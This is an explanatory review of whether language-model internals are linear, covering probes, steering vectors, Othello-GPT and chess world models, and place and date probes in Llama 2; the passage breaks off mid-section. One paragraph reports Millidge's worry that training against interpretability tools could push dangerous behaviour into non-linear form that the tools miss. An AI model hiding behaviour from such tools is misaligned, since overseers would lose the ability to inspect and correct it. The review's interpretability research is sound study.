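# Steering Vectors, Superposition and World Models: How Linear Are the Internals of Language Models?

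## What it means for a language model's internals to be linear

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer uses the results of the layers below it to compute something further about every token. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them, called the token's *activation vector*. These numbers can serve as coordinates, so an activation vector is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the coordinates mean, and a single coordinate often has no meaning that a person could name.

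The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that each *feature*, meaning a property of the input such as its language, a place or a sentiment, has its own fixed *direction* in the model's activation space. An activation vector's component along that direction gives the strength of the feature. If the hypothesis holds, a researcher can read a feature with a weighted sum and change it by adding a vector, without first understanding the network's computations.

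The idea is older than today's models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the current popularity of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. They counted 2 new papers using it that year, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also recall an early warning that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the word analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

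### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activation vectors had only two numbers, and that at some layer the vector for "cat" is (0, 0), "cats" is (1, 2), the French "chat" is (2, 1) and "chats" is (3, 3). Being French then adds (2, 1), being plural adds (1, 2), and "chats" has both added. This is the additive form of the hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ, where the activation vector *h* is the sum of one vector for each concept present.

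A *linear probe* is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight, then sums the results and a constant. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. Here 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1.5 works as a probe for French because it is positive for the two French words and negative for the English ones.

| Word | Activation vector | Probe: 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1.5 | Product with the French step: 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
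| cat | (0, 0) | −1.5 | 0 |
| cats | (1, 2) | −1.5 | 4 |
| chat | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 5 |
| chats | (3, 3) | 1.5 | 9 |

The last column gives the scores from multiplying each vector by the French step itself instead of by fitted weights. The English word "cats" scores 4, almost as much as "chat", because the plural step points partly the same way as the French one. This false signal is called *interference*. The probe avoids it because its weights, (2, −1), are perpendicular to the plural step: 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the directions of a "cat" and a "happy" feature overlap but probes still recover both features perfectly. It therefore treats linear representation (how the features add up) and linear accessibility (whether a probe can recover them) as separate assumptions.

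An *intervention* changes an activation vector while the model runs. Adding (2, 1) to the vector for "cats" gives (3, 3), the vector for "chats", and if the hypothesis is right, the model should continue as if its input had been the French word. The added vector, here (2, 1), is called a *steering vector*. Each layer of a transformer also works by addition, computing an output from the current activation vector and adding it to that vector. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and later layers can use anything that an earlier layer or a researcher has added to it.

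By simple arithmetic, adding (2, 1) always raises the probe's score by 3, even if every later layer ignores the change. We have to look at the model's output to tell whether the feature matters to the computation. A feature is *readable* if a probe can recover it, and *used* if changing it changes the output accordingly.

A probe's weights also don't make a good steering vector. Adding the French probe's weights, (2, −1), to "cats" gives (3, 1), which is 1.67 French steps and −0.33 plural steps, so the addition puts in French but also removes the plural. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the general point that a step and a probe are different kinds of object. Both are stored as lists of numbers, but they respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we double the first coordinate everywhere, the French step becomes (4, 1), while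 the probe weights that give the same readings become (1, −1). Any claim that rests on the angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Millidge's claim

In April 2023, Beren Millidge made the optimistic case for linearity in a blog post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*. He called it speculative and based it on fifteen pieces of circumstantial evidence. In some image generators, for example, moving along a straight line in the internal space puts sunglasses on a face or lengthens its hair. Linear probes can extract a fair amount of information from activations, and one method found a direction for truth without using labels. Erasing a few directions can often remove a concept from a model. People had also averaged the weights of separately fine-tuned models and found that the combined model still worked.

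He hoped linearity would let a researcher who knew the directions turn any feature up or down, blend features, or watch them as the model ran, which might yield an internal lie detector. Deep networks could, he thought, turn out to be "pretty understandable and controllable artefacts in the near future", but he saw superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, as the main obstacle.

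Millidge's evidence is uneven. Averaging models is an operation on weights, and it could succeed for reasons largely unrelated to how activations carry features. The evidence that does concern activations shows that linear tools work on the features people had tried them on. Millidge himself worried that people might notice only the linear features. He added that training a model against interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into non-linear form, where those tools would not find it. One commenter observed that linear algebra is the mathematics machine-learning researchers know best, and suspected that they were looking for places to apply it. Another cited work on erasing concepts in which one non-linear method removed part of a concept's encoding, but a different non-linear method could still extract the concept.

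In the comments, a sceptic proposed a quick test of the claim: scale a network's input and see whether the output scales by the same factor. Millidge replied that his claim was about the network's internal space, not the mapping from input to output, which is plainly non-linear. He described a network as one non-linear function that encodes the input into this space and another that decodes the output from it. Within the space, adding and scaling vectors should add and scale features. In the example above, the layers may compute (3, 3) for "chats" in any way, linear or not. He guessed that feature representations were "90% linear" but called the number completely uncalibrated.

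### One name, several hypotheses

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith pointed out that the usual statement of linearity, "networks represent features as directions", has two readings. Lee and colleagues describe the *strong form* as the claim that all features a network uses are linear directions, and the *weak form* as the claim that some are.

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several. For example, one type of recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, stores a token's position in nested shells like those of an onion, and transformers represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak form can't be refuted this way because it claims only that some features are linear, and any counterexample could be one of the others. Positive findings also have limited reach. Evidence about "king" and "queen" need not apply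 to gender bias in a sentence about a nurse, even though both are called gender, and a result for one model doesn't guarantee the same result for another.

Whether the circle of weekdays counts against linearity depends on what "linear" means. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the 2022 definition had combined two ideas, that each feature has one dimension and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now meant the second. Features are linear if they add (the vector for two features together is the sum of their vectors) and scale (a more intense feature is the same vector made longer). A feature with several dimensions can do both. Each point on its circle or surface then marks a ray from the origin. Moving outward along the ray strengthens the feature, and moving sideways changes its meaning, say from Tuesday to Wednesday. Olah expected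 that features of this kind would require little change to most interpretability work, but that if features failed to add and scale, it would be "back to the drawing board". The circle of weekdays is therefore evidence against the strong form as people usually state it, but is consistent with Olah's version if the circle does add to other features and scale.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, cut the matter along another line, by what one does with a direction. They found three versions in the literature:

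- *Subspace*: the differences between "woman" and "man", "queen" and "king" and all similar pairs lie along one line.
- *Measurement*: a linear probe can read the value of the concept.
- *Intervention*: adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then showed how the versions connect at the end of a model. There the model has turned the context *x* into a final vector λ(*x*), and every word *y* in the vocabulary has its own vector γ(*y*). The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)), so the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "queen" to that of "king" is λ(*x*) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the subspace version holds and all the male–female differences are parallel, their common direction is therefore automatically a probe on λ(*x*). To intervene, one adds to λ(*x*) a vector whose dot product with the male–female direction is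 positive and whose dot product with the direction of every independent concept, such as English–French, is zero. This raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the probability of "king" relative to "roi".

The vector used to read a concept generally differs from the one used to add it. Training doesn't determine the angles between them, because stretching the context vectors and applying the inverse stretch to the word vectors leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues proposed choosing coordinates in which independent concepts are at right angles, and proved that the two vectors then coincide. They estimated these coordinates from the covariance of the word vectors.

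The researchers tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, using 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between word pairs lined up far better than those between random pairs. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. A direction built from French and Spanish word pairs separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not, as expected. For the fragment "Long live the", the most likely next word was initially "king". As the researchers added more of the male–female vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" fell out of the top five. Part of this success follows from the model's design, since the final vector feeds directly into a formula that is linear up to the exponential. The experiment still shows that a direction averaged over many word pairs carries over to new contexts,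 and that it changes the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without affecting that of "King" relative to "king".

The evidence from right angles is weaker. Park and colleagues reported that most independent concepts were nearly perpendicular in their coordinates. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extended the framework to features with no natural opposite, such as being about an animal. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, including places where it should not. Even random vectors are close to perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, so near-perpendicularity is weak evidence about how a model represents concepts.

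### A version that an experiment can refute

Lee and colleagues draw the conclusion that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. Their own definition asks for four things to be fixed in advance: the model, the location inside it (usually a layer), the feature, and the data on which one tests the claim. The feature comes with a rule for scoring errors and a tolerance ε. It then counts as linearly represented there if some matrix *W* and constant *b* exist such that

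average over the data of error(*W* · *h*(*x*) + *b*, true value for *x*) ≤ ε,

where *h*(*x*) is the activation vector for input *x* at that location. For a yes-or-no feature this just means that a linear probe reaches a chosen accuracy.

The second half of the definition concerns use. Given such a representation, one intervenes on *h*(*x*) and checks whether the output changes as it would if the feature had a different value. A feature can be readable without being used, since a probe may detect information that does not affect the model's output.

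This definition replaces one sweeping hypothesis with a very large number of small ones, each with a tolerance that somebody has to choose, and it gives no reason to expect the next feature to behave like the last. Lee and colleagues accept these drawbacks because researchers have used the sweeping version to support conclusions it cannot justify. By their classification, a substantial share of papers invoke the hypothesis mainly to justify a linear method, often based on findings about other features in other layers. Unless researchers also try a non-linear method, they cannot tell whether it would have done better. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, across several languages. A linear probe that fails may therefore have missed something that is present in another form.

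### Why linear structure might arise

If linearity followed from how models are built or trained, researchers could expect it in new models without testing each feature. There are two main attempts to show that it does follow.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains linear representations by how models are trained. In its simplified model, a text carries hidden yes-or-no concepts, some settled by the context and others left open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open. When a context settles gender as male, training pushes the probability of "queen" relative to "king" towards zero, and does the same for every other female word relative to its male counterpart. Under the softmax formula (the exponential rule for probabilities given above), each of these ratios is the exponential of the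 product of the context vector and the difference between the two word vectors. The exponential approaches zero only if that product keeps getting more negative, so training keeps lengthening the word differences without end. By an established result about gradient descent, the standard training procedure, each difference comes to point in the one direction that separates male contexts from female ones by the widest margin. The contexts are the same for every word pair, so the differences all end up parallel.

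The central theorem assumes fixed context vectors and treats one concept at a time, and the underlying model assumes that every token reveals the value of every concept. Real training does not meet these conditions. Still, Jiang and colleagues found the predicted structure in simulations and some signs of it in Llama 2, and they concluded that linearity does not depend on the choice of architecture.

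Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linearity comes from the architecture. Layers pass information by adding to the residual stream, and important parts of a transformer read from it through linear maps, including the last step, which turns the final vector into scores for words. A feature read through a linear map must lie along the directions that map responds to, in every context. The argument is correct, but it assumes most of what we want to know, because the theorem covers only features that the model decodes linearly and doesn't establish how many features those are.

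They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its linear output step with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded too. So with a non-linear output step, training can still produce a linearly readable solution, but it doesn't have to. This result is consistent with the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, whose formula includes a linear output step, but it undercuts their remark that architecture doesn't matter, at least for a small model on one arithmetic task.

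The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues apply at most to the last layer, whose vector enters the softmax. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. In the cases Lee and colleagues collect, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and decline towards the end, political leaning is easiest to read and change in the middle, and a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Several of the non-linear representations they list come from the final layer, where the theory is strongest. They consider this mismatch an open problem. They also note that some factual relations take linear form when their terms often occur together in the training data but not when they rarely do, which neither theory predicts.

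*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes a language model as building up features of its input in the intermediate layers, then using them in the final layers to predict the next word. This could explain why features are most readable in the middle layers, just before the model starts using them. The paper's evidence is that intermediate layers give the best linear match to recordings of brain activity, which doesn't directly test where any particular feature is readable or used.

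## Board games: reading and editing the position inside a model

Board games are convenient for testing whether a feature can be read from a model's activations and whether the model uses it, because the correct answers are known. A list of moves determines where every piece stands, so researchers can compare a probe's reading with the true board. The rules also determine which moves would become legal if one piece changed, so researchers can predict exactly what an edit to the activations should do. The model's representation of the board is the simplest example of a *world model*, an internal representation of the situation that a text describes.

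### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the mover's colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, but the list of moves does not record these flips.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue a list of Othello moves with a legal move. The model has eight layers, activation vectors of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and a second version on championship games. Neither version received the rules or any information about a board.

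On games it had not seen, the main version chose an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20.4% to 23.1% of squares wrong, depending on the layer, which was not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% for linear probes on an untrained network. A non-linear probe, a small two-layer network, had an error rate of only 1.7% at the seventh layer. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of the squares, so its success depended on something the transformer had learned.

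To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked one square in a partly played game and adjusted the activation vector in small steps until the non-linear probe's prediction for that square changed to a different disc. An edit at a single layer did not last. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc because it could still use information the edit had not changed. They therefore repeated the edit at each of the last five layers.

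For an altered board with *N* legal moves, the error count is the number of legal moves missing from the model's *N* most probable moves, plus the number of illegal moves among them. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised replies to those boards, because they never came up in training.

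The researchers also edited the squares one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's top predicted move fell. In the version trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal.

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". If so, Othello-GPT was a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, because the model used a feature that no linear probe could read.

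### Why it looked non-linear

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead probed the same model for whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

On black's turn, "mine" means black, and on white's turn it means white, so colour is the *exclusive-or* of ownership and turn. With the coding below, a disc is white when exactly one of the two is 1. The last column shows what a linear formula with weights *a* and *b* and constant *k* would give in each case.

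| Whose turn | Ownership | Colour | *a* × turn + *b* × ownership + *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| black (0) | mine (0) | black | *k* |
| black (0) | yours (1) | white | *b* + *k* |
| white (1) | mine (0) | white | *a* + *k* |
| white (1) | yours (1) | black | *a* + *b* + *k* |

A working probe for white must give a positive number in both white rows and a negative number in both black rows. But the numbers in the two white rows add up to *a* + *b* + 2*k*, and so do the numbers in the two black rows. The same sum can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works.

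If the model stores ownership and turn but has no separate direction for colour, a linear colour probe must fail, while a non-linear probe can combine the two and succeed. The size of the failure fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in the original data were empty, and emptiness is easy to read linearly. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, and the linear probes of Li and colleagues were right 77% to 80% of the time. (The table in Nanda and colleagues lists 62% to 75% for the same kind of probe. Either range is far below the non-linear probe's 98%.)

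In hindsight, ownership is the more natural feature because the rules are the same for both players, so a model that represents pieces as "mine" or "yours" can use the same computation on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens, attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

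They warned against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They gave the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron representing the square of the distance between two objects. This could be called a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and Newton's law uses the square. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence against the linearity of the feature it was trained on, but a closely related feature may still be linear. This also makes the strong form of the hypothesis harder to refute than it seems, because a defender can always propose another feature. Such a proposal is meaningful only if someone can name the feature and test it, as was possible here.

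The linear directions also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer, with no step-by-step adjustment. This reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10, close to the non-linear method's 0.12. Pushing a square towards "empty" reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Although these vectors were probe weights, any disturbance of other features was too small to affect the predicted moves much.

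The model also linearly represents which discs have just flipped. Subtracting the direction for one flipped disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model uses this feature too, although the edit is less precise.

From about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which does not fit a simple account in which the model works out the board first and then its moves. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut that ignores much of the board may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the model's internal board still worked in this phase, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the model has several circuits for the same task, or makes a rough prediction early and refines it with the board later.

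Other networks trained on Othello have given similar results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of T5, Mistral and Llama 2. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

### How much of the accuracy requires computing the game

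A score of 99% sounds close to perfect, but some of it comes cheaply. Many squares are empty, and many discs still have the colour with which they arrived. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well one can predict the board without working out any flips. He fitted standard prediction methods to simple facts about each square: its position, the move number, whether anyone had played there, who, and how long ago. The best of them was right on about 80% of squares. Garg calls this score the *floor*. The *ceiling* is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board, and the gap between the two is the *headroom*. The share of it that a probe recovers is

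(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For the linear ownership probe, which was right on 98.6% of squares, Garg calculates a share of 92%. (The rounded figures in the table below would give a slightly higher one.)

| | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, ignoring flips | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe | 74% | 99% |
| Non-linear probe | 89% | 98% |
| Headroom recovered by the linear probe | −30% | 92% |

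The linear colour probe's 74% accuracy is no evidence that the model computes the board, because a method that has no access to the model and ignores the central rule of the game does better. The linear ownership probe correctly classifies most of the squares that depend on flips, so the activations must encode the results of those flips.

Both numbers depend on the choice of floor. If the floor uses only position and move number, it falls to 62%, and even the linear colour probe recovers a third of the headroom. Garg's floor, which includes disc placement, is more useful because the headroom above it is exactly what the flips add. He also trained his probes on fewer positions than the original studies, which probably explains why his non-linear colour probe reached only 89%. He treats his headroom figures as lower bounds.

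The share of headroom measures only how well the board can be read from the model's activations. The edits by Li et al. and Nanda et al. show that the model also uses this representation of the board.

### How the model computes the board

A program would compute the board by replaying the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and information passes through each once, so it can't replay a 60-move game this way and has to process many moves in parallel.

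In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that the model does this with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules. They describe a neuron in the second layer that follows the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 become "theirs". This is a reasonable guess about a common situation, but the game's actual rule also depends on the colours of the discs. They also found neurons in the middle and later layers that respond to particular patterns that make a move legal.

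In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activity. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons in several layers with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

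A finer test gave weaker results. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose a pattern of three squares that makes a move there legal, such as a diagonal, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched it. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 in control cases, where a different pattern did. Outside the middle of the board, the probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, against 0.8% of control cases. The neurons contribute to the behaviour their trees describe, but the probability rarely fell that far, so other parts of the model evidently contribute as well.

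The model can use this bag of heuristics to compute the board and still have a world model, because "world model" refers to the resulting representation of the board, however the model computes it. A general procedure for flipping discs would work on any board, but a collection of local rules can fail in unusual positions, where training did little to correct its errors.

The board itself, once computed, seems to have more structure than a list of separate directions. Linear probes use 192 of them, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe in which each square has one vector **r**, shared across all three states, and each state has one vector **f**, shared across all squares. A linear map turns the model's activation vector into a matrix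 *B*, and the score for a given state on a given square is

score = **r**ᵀ *B* **f**.

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the linear probes. The linear probes reached only 85% when compressed to the same size by an ordinary method. So the directions for "D4 is mine" and "E5 is mine" share some structure, as do those for "D4 is mine" and "D4 is empty". The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours represent neighbouring squares on the board, a much higher share than for control probes trained on artificial activations.

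Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg used the shared vectors to edit one or several squares at once and reported close to zero errors. Several edits can be added together, which is good evidence that the features add, as Chris Olah's definition of linearity requires. However, the researchers tried a range of strengths for each test position, so the experiment shows that a suitable combination exists for a position, not that one fixed strength works for all positions. They also don't claim that the model itself uses separate square and state vectors. The linear directions may be projections of a more structured representation, or the structure may just be a compact way to describe the directions.

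### Broken rules

A model can represent the board correctly and still break the rules for how the board changes. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sorted illegal moves into three types: those onto an occupied square, those onto an empty square that enclose no opposing discs, and those that would be legal if it were the other player's turn. The total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises over a game but reaches only about 7% near the end. This measure is stricter than the 0.01% error rate, which considers only the model's first choice.

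Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three types of illegal move. Cao and colleagues then looked for a sign of rule-breaking that needs no labelled examples. They measured how far the layer-5 activation vector moves from one turn to the next. Their score rises when these steps become unusually short compared with those just before. In random pairs of one illegal and one legal move, the illegal move scored higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rose to about 75% after they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. A detector this weak would raise many false alarms. The result is also only a correlation, since they did not test whether editing the activations could cause a violation.

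Training data strongly affect how well the model learns the game. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which Vafa and colleagues tested the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That version accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games.

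### Chess models under attack

Most of the Othello evidence comes from positions drawn at random, which may miss rare failures. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such failures in chess. They call a model *sound* if its top-ranked move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample disproves soundness. To find one, an attacker plays white against the model and at each turn picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

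They used four training methods to train 24 models on six sets of games, some random and some from strong players or chess engines. None of the models was sound. Those trained on the larger sets chose legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of ordinary test positions, but the attacker forced an illegal move in 97% of its games against the model trained in the standard way on 10 million random games.

A model trained on 16 million human games looked much safer, with a failure rate just under 40%, but the rate rose to 86% when Balogh and Jelasity began each game with 60 random legal moves. They suggest that such a model tends to steer the game back towards familiar positions, so its weaknesses seldom show.

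They also asked whether the board read by a linear probe has anything to do with the move the model makes. Several results suggested that it has little:

- An attacker that tried to make the probe misread the board was often no better than one that moved at random. Against the 10-million-game model it succeeded in 54% of games, and random moves succeeded in 67%.
- Training the model to predict the board along with the next move made it hardly any sounder.
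- When the attack on the probe did produce an illegal move from the 10-million-game model, that move was legal on the probe's board only 14% of the time. In the other cases the probe's board already ruled the move out, and the model made it anyway.
- The change to the activation vector that would most improve the probe's reading was almost perpendicular to the change that would most improve the predicted move.

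Near-perpendicularity is weak evidence here too. The third result is the most informative because it distinguishes between missing information and unused information as causes of an illegal move. In most of these cases, the information needed to avoid the mistake was readable from the activations.

This conclusion may not apply to Othello-GPT. The chess probes read only the last layer, where the model may already have converted the board into a choice of move. In Othello-GPT, the non-linear probe's error rises from 1.7% at the seventh layer to 4.6% at the eighth, and successful edits start several layers earlier. The chess probes also label pieces as white or black, the labelling that failed in Othello. Most importantly, unlike these chess tests, the Othello experiments edit the board inside the model and check how its move changes. The moves change as predicted, so the Othello experiments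 remain the stronger evidence that a model uses its internal board.

The chess study weakens the inference from "the model uses its board" to "the model has learned the rules". Othello-GPT's error rate on random games is only 0.01%, but the chess models' averages looked just as reassuring. The editing experiments also used sampled positions, not ones chosen to make the model fail. Othello-GPT already has at least one small weakness, which involves passes. The move list omits them, so after a player with no legal move has to pass, counting moves no longer reveals whose turn it is. Garg found that the model's next move was legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. An attacker like the one used in chess could search for worse positions. Edits at those positions could then show whether the model had represented the board incorrectly, or had represented it correctly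 but not used it.

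## Maps: place coordinates, capitals and taxi routes

Unlike Othello-GPT, a model trained on ordinary text has no complete state to check a probe's output against. But many things mentioned in its training data have an exact position in space or time, such as a city's coordinates or a book's publication year. Researchers have used the same linear probes to look for those positions.

### Latitude, longitude and dates in Llama 2

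In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) built six datasets of names and headlines with known locations or dates. Three contain places: about 40,000 around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. The other three cover the death years of historical figures over 3,000 years, the release dates of songs, films and books since 1950, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name or headline through Llama 2, recorded the activation vector at its last token, and fitted probes on some of them to predict the locations or dates of the rest.

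The table shows results from a layer 60% of the way through the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. Probes are scored by *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that they account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
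| New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The non-linear probe, a small network with 256 neurons, fit almost no better than the linear one. The fit improved steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was better for larger models. Asking for a place's coordinates before giving its name made little difference, so the model seems to compute a place's rough location even without being prompted for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the fit noticeably worse.

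### What the probe might be adding up

A high *R*² on the world dataset is less demanding than it sounds. Most of the variation in latitude and longitude lies between countries, so a formula that knew only the country of each place would already score well. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves. Suppose a model had one direction for "is in France", another for "is in Japan" and so on, and nothing resembling a coordinate. A probe could still compute

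latitude = 46 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan) − 25 × (in Australia) + …

and would put Marseille at 46° north, close to its true 43°. The numbers 46, 36 and −25 come from the labels that the researchers supplied. The map would then be in the probe, and the model would hold only a list of memberships that it never combines.

To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. A probe like the one in the example above would have no weight for the missing country and could not place it. They scored each place by its *proximity error*, the share of places whose predicted positions fall closer to its true position than its own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average error more than doubled when the country was missing, from 0.071 to 0.164, but was still far better than chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures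 hardly changed the error (0.115 against 0.119), while leaving out a borough of New York brought it close to chance (0.433). The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance.

Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, because memberships can be nested. A probe fitted without France can still learn a weight for "is in Europe" from Spain and Germany, which would shift its predictions for French cities in roughly the right direction.

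Later work makes the nested version of the objection more plausible. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions such as "part of Japan" and "part of Eastern Asia" in four newer models. They fitted their method on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B it assigned 68% of the test items to the correct parent. They also edited activation vectors, for example by subtracting "part of France" from those for Paris and adding "part of Germany", and in 67% of cases the new parent became more probable than the old one. So models have membership features that affect their output. A latitude direction could exist alongside them, but the probe's accuracy is no longer good evidence for it.

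One way to test whether a model uses longitude is to move Paris east along the longitude direction, which should change the model's answers about, say, local time. Gurnee and Tegmark did not run this test, but they did find individual neurons whose weights resemble the probe's direction, and changed those. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they held one time neuron at a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. They also switched off four neurons, one at a time, and looked for the words that became hardest to predict. For one space neuron, these were mostly codes for types of climate, and for another they included "Europe" in phrases like "one of the oldest cities in".

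These experiments show that particular neurons correlated with place and time contribute to predictions that depend on place and time, but they don't show that the model uses the two-dimensional map the probe produces. Holding one neuron fixed also differs from moving the activations along a direction spread across thousands of coordinates.

### Probe directions that change nothing

The closest test of the directions themselves used birth years in Llama 2 7B. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, chose birth years because earlier work had already found a direction for them that changes the model's output. If a probe's direction didn't change the output, the probe would therefore be at fault.

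The researchers gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded the layer 8 activation vector at the end of the name. To test a direction, they took two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's component along that direction with the second person's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its answer for the first person should move from the 1920s to the 1980s.

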